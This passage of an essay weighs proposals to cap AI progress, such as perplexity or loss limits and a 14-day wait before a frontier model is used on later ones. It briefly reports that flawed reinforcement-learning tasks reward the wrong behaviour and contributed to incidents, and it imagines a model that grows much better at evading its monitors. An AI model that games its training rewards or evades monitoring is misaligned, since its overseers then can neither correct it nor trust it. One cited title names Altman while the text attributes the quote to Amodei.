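Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He compared reasoning models that anyone can download and that had the same perplexity but came out at different times. Their scores on an index of general capability rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best downloadable reasoning models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would,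 especially once a cap had pushed companies to put all their effort into other methods of improvement.

That shift in effort also worries Kaplan because reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and a badly designed task can reward the wrong behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of these training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on the first stage could therefore slow the growth of one kind of ability while making the resulting models less trustworthy.

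*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports from Anthropic's post that developers could also use the waiting time to find better ways of training. Once the limit rose, they could apply all these improvements at once. The next model might then be a larger jump than any the limit was meant to prevent, and people would have less experience with the steps in between.

Kaplan wants developers to track extra measures alongside loss, which would close the most obvious loophole, but these measures are harder to interpret. One of them is how much a model speeds up AI research, and that autumn Anthropic and METR could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for it. Someone would also have to decide what happens when the measures conflict, for instance when a model is only slightly more capable but much better at evading its monitors.

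Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This rule avoids the problem of measurement and is easy to check, but it is date-based, so the 14 days end even if no one has found out whether the model is safe to use.
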